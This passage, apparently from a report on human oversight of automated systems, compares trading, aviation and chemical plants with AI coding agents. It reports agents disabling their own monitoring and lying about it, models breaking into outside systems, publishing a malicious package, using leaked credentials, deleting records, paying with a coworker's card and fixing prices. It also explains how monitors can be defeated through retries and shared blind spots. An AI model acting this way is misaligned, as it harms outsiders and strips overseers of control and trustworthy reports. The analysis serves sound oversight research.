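Firms adopt controls when the loss would be their own, as Google and several oil companies did. But they adopt them against failures they have suffered or can imagine, and less readily when the controls would slow them down relative to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on stronger market discipline than this, although it also allows for regulation.

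### Regulators on both sides

Regulation NMS sped up automation at the NYSE, and the FAA's 1965 workload test made smaller crews easier to approve. EASA, by contrast, has held back solo flying during cruise.

The cases differ in which harm the regulator was trying to reduce. The SEC wanted investors to get better prices, and slow human replies made that harder, while EASA was trying to prevent accidents. If the SEC had asked the NYSE to show that matching engines handled a crisis as well as specialists did, floor trading might have lasted longer.

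The number of bodies that can block a change also matters. According to AviTrader, solo cruise flying would need approval from the UN's aviation agency, individual airlines and their pilots' unions. By contrast, one US commission could change the order rules for every American stock exchange. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) presents EASA's pause as a response to union opposition. The unions did make the change harder, but EASA's researchers also had doubts.

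### Why aviation kept people and trading did not

The cases differ partly because an exchange has a safe state, while an aircraft in flight does not. Liability, insurance and the visibility of deaths are other possible explanations, though not equally convincing ones.

*Liability.* Yadav argues that the law has become much less effective at controlling automated trading. Punishing only deliberate wrongdoing leaves out costly accidents. A negligence standard does not cover reasonable risks whose harm spreads across markets within seconds. Strict liability, which punishes any error, is a poor fit when some errors are unavoidable. A firm can also cause more damage than it can pay for. Her 2015 summary of the argument uses Knight as one example, although most of the measured loss fell on Knight itself. She suggests making exchanges cover what firms can't pay, partly through an industry fund,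 and concedes that this could encourage traders to take more risk. Exchanges already face some legal risk. In December 2017 a US appeals court surprised them by letting investors proceed with a class action against several of them (Yadav 2019, *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*).

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) argues that aviation law continued to focus on finding a responsible person even as autopilots took over the flying. Elish later used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to Air France 447 and to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Newspapers blamed the plant's operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But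 the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument the operators used instead was misleading.

The need for someone to blame probably doesn't explain much about why manufacturers keep pilots in the cockpit, since one pilot would serve that purpose as well as two. Elish's idea better explains who takes the blame after an accident than how many pilots an airline employs.

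An insurer that charges risky airlines more has a reason to inspect them and gives them a reason to improve. The same should hold for chemical plants. But the sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a large reinsurer that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing fires. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, and the remaining inspectors then accepted riskier buildings. This one case shows only that insurers' interest in safety can weaken. There is little evidence that insurance determined who stayed in the decision loop in any of the three industries.

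The explanation with the most support is that aviation deaths are visible. In one week of July 1996, 842 people died on American roads without national news coverage, while the 230 deaths on TWA flight 800 became the year's top story, according to Cobb and Primo's *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*. Days after the crash, 83 percent of regular fliers told pollsters that airlines and the government should spend more on safety even if tickets cost more. Cobb and Primo quote Perrow's view that aviation is "uniquely favored to support safety efforts", because its victims are identifiable, die at once and can include members of Congress, and because a strong union resists blaming the pilots.

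Press attention has not faded as flying has become safer. *Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News* (Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues, 2018) studied Dutch newspapers from 1991 to 2015. PsyPost's *Analysis of aviation incidents shows how news develops a life of its own* reports that coverage of crashes rose while the number of incidents fell. A regulator that approved flights with only one pilot would therefore face intense scrutiny after the first accident, even if accidents remained very rare.

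The effect seems to work through politics more than through share prices. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, investors sold shares in low-cost airlines generally, while those of major carriers rose slightly. But Scheraga and Ornstein conclude in *Market forces and airline safety* that such movements reflect short-term trading and do not directly motivate better safety.

Shipping is a rough comparison. It also kills people, but Perrow thought its incentives for safety were much weaker. He argued that its victims tend to be poorly organised and of low status, and that those harmed by spills are anonymous, as a mariners' forum discussion, *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, relays. Chemical plants probably fall in between. Perrow notes that the US petrochemical industry's safety statistics left out deaths among contractors, who did much of its most dangerous work.

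In trading, a typical victim pays slightly too much for a share and never finds out. Such losses don't draw public attention the way deaths do, and no union of small investors was bargaining over the specialist's job.

The three industries differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. In aviation, deaths are visible, pilots have a strong union, several regulators hold a veto, and a plane cannot be made safe by shutting it down in flight. We cannot confidently say which of these kept the second pilot in the cockpit.

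### The accidents and industries that are missing

The eight cases also amount to something closer to three independent observations, because three come from financial markets and three from aviation, often with the same regulators. All three industries survived automation and kept good records. An industry that automated badly and collapsed, or that tried automation and went back to manual work, would be harder to find.

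After a famous accident, investigators look for conditions that were present beforehand, but, as Perrow points out, nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The Chicago Fed's interviews suggest that hasty software releases like Knight's were not rare, and most firms that made them did not suffer a comparable loss. Such releases may still be dangerous, but Knight's near-bankruptcy alone cannot show how dangerous they are.

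Chemical leaks show how much a famous case can mislead. The 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. Someone who studied only Bhopal would overestimate how often such a leak kills thousands. American death tolls alone would also mislead, because they leave out how often a plant came close.

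Hindsight affects inspectors too. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a similar but much smaller leak. After the leak, they fined the company and judged that an accident had been bound to happen.

Which accidents become known also depends on how openly companies discuss them. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), Perrow explains that many of his examples from the chemical industry are European because firms there talked about their problems more freely. American companies told him they did not want to discuss theirs in public.

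This bias casts the most doubt on the pattern that limits are introduced after losses. When a limit is set early and prevents a disaster, there is no crash or public inquiry to record it, so such limits are probably more common than the record suggests. The bias has less effect on the finding that people do not approve actions taken in microseconds, because that finding depends on human reaction times rather than on which accidents became famous.

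Reports of near misses can fill some of the gap. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after a confusing chart and a misunderstanding with air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the same hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA lacked. The next year the US government set up a national reporting system, run by NASA to keep it independent of the FAA, and promised pilots immunity in all but extreme cases. The system soon received more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted something similar for nuclear power and shipping, where often the only accidents available for study were those too large to hide.

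## Whether oversight of AI agents is following the same course

Trading floors and refineries took decades to move from human approval to automatic control. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025, made a similar change in about 18 months. If agents in general follow the same course as the older industries, four things should happen.

| Prediction | Test | What would count against it |
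|---|---|---|
| People stop approving routine actions one by one | By the end of 2027, most widely used coding agents run ordinary commands without asking | Makers bring back approval of each action as the default |
| Automated limits and monitors take over the checking | By the end of 2027, the same agents come with a machine check that can block an action | Agents commonly run with neither a person nor a machine checking them |
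| Governments require such limits only after a large loss | Until the end of 2028, no major government requires automated limits on agents' actions unless an agent's error has first killed someone or cost about as much as Knight's $460 million | A requirement takes effect first |
| People stay longest where deaths are visible and the law names someone responsible | In 2030, doctors still approve each treatment an agent proposes, while few programmers approve each command | Approval disappears from medicine as fast as from programming |

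The dates are rough, but they make the predictions testable. The best evidence so far concerns the first two, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

### From approving to interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before taking an action. Users could switch this off, and did so more often as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

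Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving actions to monitoring them, which would be a shift from in the loop to on the loop. But an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same users as not intervening much more often.

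Most turns are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest are growing. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from just under 25 minutes in late September.

The company also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, so human checks had not disappeared by early 2026. That figure is an upper bound, because the classifying software sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent), partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

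People have kept more control over what AI agents should achieve than over how they do it. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Each instruction set off about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. Refinery operators similarly moved from turning valves to choosing set points.

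### An experiment on human approval

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. The same article reports that users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, but they may simply have preferred another design. Better evidence that people are leaving the decision loop is that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

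Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who were working on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. The company then gave the same commands to a *classifier*, an AI program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Its published totals imply the following results:

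| | Tester caught the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only six. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so they were a poor backup.

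At the error rate and costs in the earlier cost model, having a person review the classifier's decisions would cost $1 per decision and prevent about 6 cents of loss, so even a firm that bore all the damage would drop the reviewer.

The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so the 13.6 percent catch rate may be too low for real work. The test also used obvious dangers, and people might do relatively better on errors that take knowledge of a particular business to spot. Still, only a large correction would reverse the result. The testers got worse with repetition, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

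Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Software that approves the agent's actions

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

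The classifier checks each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, much as the NYSE's Hybrid Market returned a stock to its specialist when the price moved too fast. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are meant to stay blocked unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command themselves.

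This is more a monitor than an automated limit like a price band, which only compares two numbers. The classifier has to judge what an action means, and it can be wrong. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, it missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent through hidden instructions in auto mode, and every attempt failed. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 percent of such attempts without the classifier, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

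The first two predictions have therefore come true early for one major product. No regulator ordered the change, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will build engineered controls because customers want them. But many users had dropped the human check before the replacement was ready, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. The company also had a reason besides safety to build auto mode, since business customers who adopted it submitted about 25 percent more code changes.

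### What developers do instead of watching

Usage data cannot show what people think when they let an agent run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They also reviewed the finished work. They rarely watched the agent while it ran, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble midway, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. This makes it doubtful that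 rising interruption rates reflect close monitoring.

Reviewing finished code was hard too, because there was a lot of it and the developers had not written it. If they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again. They coped with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
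- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Tests are a reasonable shortcut if someone else wrote them. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both, a common-cause failure. Some of the developers knew this and focused on reviewing the tests.

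The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is roughly the best approach under the cost model. The sample was small and the developers worked at well-funded firms, so Dhanorkar and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply generally.

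### The right answer from one fly

Another field study, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The method matters as much as the result in such research.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. If three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, the average is 10, and an agent that measures only the middle fly also gets 10. In the laboratory, the agent's answer similarly fell within the accepted range, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached it.

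The lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without reporting an error, and the graph looks plausible. The Texas City operator likewise had no reason to look further, because the reading he saw was believable.

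The laboratory could give the agent more detailed instructions to prevent such mistakes, but then the scientists would do more of the work themselves. Checking the agent's records afterwards is also slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. A person reading at normal speed would need about half an hour to get through them.

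These scientists were looking for errors, and they knew the correct method. The cases show what a busy user could miss, but not how often agents make such mistakes.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others.

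| Step in the argument | Main evidence | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve many requests stop reading them | Users' own reports | AI agents |
| They replace careful checks with shortcuts | The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | AI agents |
| They accept wrong suggestions, especially fluent ones | Experiments with decision aids and chatbots | Other AI systems |
| They lose skills they no longer practise | Bainbridge's argument and later automation research, with some early studies of AI use | Mostly older automation |
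| Their careless approvals train future agents to seek easy approval | Reasoning about how developers use human feedback | A possible effect that nobody has yet demonstrated |

Anthropic's experiment also supports the first step, since the testers' catch rate fell during a session. But tiredness could explain that fall, and people recover from tiredness faster than they rebuild a lost skill. To show that overseeing agents erodes skill, researchers would need to test the same people over months or years. The field studies are also less independent of this argument than they look, because Samir Passi co-wrote both of them and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

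One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper's answer is that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is plausible, but the Claude Code data also fit the view that people are adapting by dropping a check they are bad at and putting more effort into plans.

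Another objection is that better-aligned agents will not need human oversight. One reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that feedback from inattentive people is a poor way to achieve them.

Their practical proposals are useful even if the long-term effect turns out to be small. They suggest regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and not letting anyone approve an agent's work if they benefit from its approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would test human reviewers much as a proof test checks a safety trip, and it would give firms a measured value of *q*, which most now have to guess.

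### Controls copied from trading

If people cannot keep up with AI agents, trading is one place to look for alternatives to human intervention. *Illusion of Control*, a 2025 workshop paper from the AI conference NeurIPS, uses Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash to argue that human intervention fails in fast markets. It proposes circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints that firms approve before a model runs, and agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to people. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has raised a similar idea for trading agents.

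Several trading controls already have rough counterparts for agents in general:

| Control in trading | Counterpart for an AI agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk control | A check on each action before it runs | Claude Code's classifier |
| Limit on a firm's total position | A cap on how much an agent can spend, delete or send in total | Budgets for computing time or tool use, which Passi and Singh describe |
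| Circuit breaker | A pause after repeated warning signs | Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks |
| Kill switch | Cutting off the agent's passwords and access | Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can do this |

The total cap deserves more attention than it gets. Knight and Citigroup both had checks on individual orders but no effective block on their total. An agent deleting 10,000 customer records one at a time could likewise pass every check if each deletion looked reasonable by itself. A counter could stop it after 100 deletions, whatever the reason for them. Caps are harder to set for actions that have no natural size, such as sending an e-mail.

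Self-monitoring is the weakest part of the workshop paper's proposal, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether its actions are safe. Knight's loss is imperfect evidence against human intervention, because its staff had time to disconnect the router but no instructions for doing so.

### The European duty of human oversight

European law appears to go in the opposite direction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

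However, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, the kind of rule Anthropic has argued against. Supervisory control can satisfy the article if the supervisor has enough information and a working way to stop the system. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes grading exams, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not ordinary programming. The Act therefore does little to stop the change under way in coding agents.

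The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. A regulation adopted this year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses on that list and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The oversight duty itself did not change. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendment for only delaying the requirements.

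This history counts against the third prediction. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before general-purpose agents were in wide use, so lawmakers did not wait for an agent to cause a disaster. The Act does not refute the narrower test in the table, because Article 14 requires human oversight, not automated limits on what agents do. The delay also fits a weaker version of the pattern, in which rules are easier to postpone when no disaster has made them urgent. If the duties take effect on schedule in December 2027, they will be a clearer example of a government acting early than most examples from the older industries.

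A legally required human check can still be a poor one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants were told that university rules required a human check, and they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses. The time limit was artificial, but an employer trying to comply cheaply could set a similar one.

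The Act also complicates the fourth prediction. It will require human oversight of software that grades exams or assesses loan applications, even though mistakes in these tasks don't kill anyone. In Europe, people may therefore keep a role in some decisions that the older industries would have left to machines.

There is little evidence yet about agents in work where mistakes can kill people. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, programming accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 on a ten-point scale of independence, while those that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7. That difference is in the predicted direction, but the company chose these examples because they were extreme, and some of the trades may have been simulations.

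## Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

An automatic cutoff on a fuel tank works under three favourable conditions: a sensor can measure the level, the cutoff is separate from the gauge it backs up, and the petrol can't act to bypass it. Controls on AI agents often lack all three, although agents also have advantages for oversight that no refinery or airliner has.

### Limits need something to measure

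An automated limit requires a quantity that a machine can measure and that stays below a threshold as long as the harm is acceptable. Share prices, altitude and tank pressure are such quantities, but no instrument measures how misleading an e-mail is, so a rule like "do not mislead the client" cannot be turned into an automated limit.

Suppose an office furniture dealer lets an AI agent order stock, set prices and answer customers. The agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $2,000 per payment and $10,000 a day. It can read customer records but not delete or export them, and it must keep prices within 20 percent of the list price.

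| What the agent does | What the limits do |
|---|---|
| Orders 200 chairs at $60 instead of 20 | Block the $12,000 payment |
| Repeats a correct $1,500 order again and again | Stop it after six orders, at $9,000 |
| Tries to pay a fake invoice from an unknown firm | Block it |
| Tries to delete a customer's record | Block it |
| Orders $1,500 of unwanted chairs every working day | Nothing, though this costs $30,000 over 20 days |
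| Pays with a colleague's company card | Nothing, if they cover only the agent's own account |
| Agrees with a rival's agent to raise prices by 10 percent | Nothing, since 10 percent is within the range |
| Tells a school that flammable chairs are fire-resistant | Nothing |

Two of the failures in the lower half have happened in training or tests. Anthropic reports that one of its models paid with a coworker's card during training, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. In a simulated business, another model found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

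The limits are still worth having because they cap what the agent can spend from its own account at $10,000 a day, however badly it misunderstands its job. No AI monitor can guarantee that. But a false claim about fire safety could cost far more than the chairs, and catching it requires reading the e-mail and judging whether the claim is true, a judgment that will sometimes be wrong.

Firms can often replace a vague rule with a narrower one that software can enforce. The dealer could let the agent make safety claims only by copying them from the manufacturer's data sheet, though this would not catch a misleading omission. Firms have the same problem with human sales staff, and they manage it by reviewing samples of their work, handling complaints and paying compensation. Trading also has wrongs that cannot be measured. For example, a price band cannot detect spoofing, because spoofing depends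 on what the trader intended. The difference between trading and AI agents is therefore one of degree, but it is large because much of the work firms want from agents is writing and judgement.

### Agents that get around their controls

A block on Knight Capital's total position would have stopped its router permanently, because the router could not look for a way around it. Developers build agents to try another approach when one fails, so an agent may treat a safeguard as another obstacle to get around.

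In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine engineering work inside the company had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) adds that nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

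In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

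Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

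Anthropic did not find that its models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as severe. Anthropic has an interest in these conclusions and has already revised one of them. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, relying on what the models said they believed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

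Neither disclosure is evidence that an agent tried to escape human control for its own sake. But even without that motive, an agent may defeat a safeguard through persistence alone. Suppose a monitor catches 89 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in its experiment with paid testers, and its misses are random. An agent that tries 20 versions of a dangerous action then has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the system stops the agent after three blocks in a row, as Claude Code does, the chance falls to about 30 percent.

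The older industries did have to deal with people who worked around their limits. At Citigroup, the hard blocks held because the trader could not remove them. A developer can similarly deny an agent the access it would need to change its own monitoring. After the October incidents, OpenAI updated the software that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. According to Zorz, the company also plans to automatically shut down any type of work that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored.

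This solution works as long as the agent cannot break into the system that enforces the limit. Few traders could have hacked their bank's order gateway, but Anthropic's incidents involved models skilled at breaking into computers. Limits on such agents have to withstand a capable attacker every day, which safety systems in chemical plants have rarely had to do.

### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

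A well-designed shutdown system has its own sensors and logic. An AI monitor often has the same developer and similar training data as the agent, and it may rely on the agent's account of its actions. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, multiplying their failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail, as it does for safety systems with common-cause failures.

Anthropic tested two of its monitors on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was auto mode, Claude Code's classifier. The other uses another Claude model to review an agent's work afterwards.

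| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Later review, with the agent's reasoning | Later review, without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing |

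In the worst incident, the reviewing model also accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. This was a common-cause failure, because the same biased reasoning led to the harmful action and disabled the check. Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer would have solved that problem, but the reviewer would then have missed the internal research model, which it caught only because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and mentioned it in its reasoning.

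A company could run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either review finds a problem. That would have caught all three incidents, though three cases are too few to estimate how well it would work in general. A monitor from a different developer would share fewer flaws with the agent, but probably still some, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the incidents, which makes this weaker evidence.

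Barriers that involve no AI judgement are the best protection against shared flaws. The company believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But one outside partner had built all four tests, and all four lacked this barrier. As at Buncefield, a safeguard designed to be separate still depended on someone setting it up correctly.

### Twelve weeks between models

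An aircraft type builds up a safety record over decades, and airlines have flown versions of the Boeing 737 for more than half a century. An AI model may be obsolete before anyone has learned how it fails. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and its evaluation of the successor, Mythos 5.1, on September 1.

Agents can complete tasks quickly, which partly makes up for the shortage of time. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about 3 million tasks without a failure. An agent that completes 100,000 tasks a day would reach that number in a month. But this method covers only failures that somebody notices, and a month of ordinary office work is little evidence of how the agent will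 behave in a rare emergency.

Small changes in training can also affect a model's behaviour without showing up clearly in tests. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries and one without. In some of these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

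Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests, whereas a wing bends the same way on a test rig as in flight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, and so appear safer than it is.

When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the break-ins in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every run with such an action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so these figures may overstate how often the models would harm a real company. But in the actual incidents, some models had also concluded, wrongly, that they were in a simulation.

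Replacing models frequently at least spreads improvements quickly. The harmful share in Anthropic's simulation fell by more than half in one model generation, while the redesigned 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service. But a new model can bring new faults, and evaluators have little time to find them. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to evaluate Mythos 5.1 and had ten business days of access for its own tests, whereas TCAS had thousands of hours of trials on airliners.

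### Tasks that nobody listed in advance

Engineers can design a plant's safety system around a list of hazards because a distillation column has one purpose and a known set of valves. The system may provide no protection against a hazard missing from the list.

Developers sell the same agent for writing code, booking travel and answering customers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions such an agent might take, and that testing long sequences costs much more than testing single answers. Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight refers to the use of AI "for a specific task", but a general-purpose agent has no specific task until somebody gives it one.

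Recent failures illustrate the gap between testing and use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not captured, even during limited use by its own staff. One problem OpenAI found was that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

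A customer can still limit an agent to a fixed task. If a shop uses an agent only to approve refunds of up to $100, its staff can list most of what might go wrong. But the shop gives up some of the flexibility it paid for, and a rival that lets its agent do more may look more efficient until something fails.

Other limits work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the trouble. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading whether the cause is a pandemic or a faulty algorithm. Similarly, a cap on an agent's total spending or deletions covers hazards nobody listed, as long as the harm shows up in something countable.

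### Losses that fall on outsiders

Knight bore most of the measured loss from its own software, but agents can harm people who have no contract with either the developer or the user. In one of the incidents Anthropic described, a model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own files and then notified everyone affected. Anthropic did not find one incident from January 2026 until August.

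Some harm may never be traced to its source. The Next Web describes a two-month campaign on a public website in which agents shared ways around the site's restrictions and set up backup pages after moderators began removing content. Account names and hosting details suggested a connection to OpenAI but did not prove one. OpenAI had agreed to use 20 percent more computing power for new safety monitoring, but that monitoring did not reveal the campaign.

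In the cost model, a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss drops checks that would benefit society. If victims cannot identify whose agent harmed them, the firm's share could be even smaller. Breeden lists liability for mistaken or fraudulent payments by agents among the big issues for regulators and industry. When firms bear only part of the loss, the case for relying on market forces is weaker, but not the case for engineered controls that the law requires.

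The older industries also harmed outsiders, including airline passengers and Buncefield's neighbours, and courts and regulators made companies pay for some of the damage. Making companies pay could be easier with agents, because a developer's records can link a harmful action to the instruction that led to it. But the developer holds those records, so victims would depend on its honesty or on a law that forces disclosure. Outsiders can also protect themselves to some extent, as the software repository did when it removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour.

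### What is easier with agents

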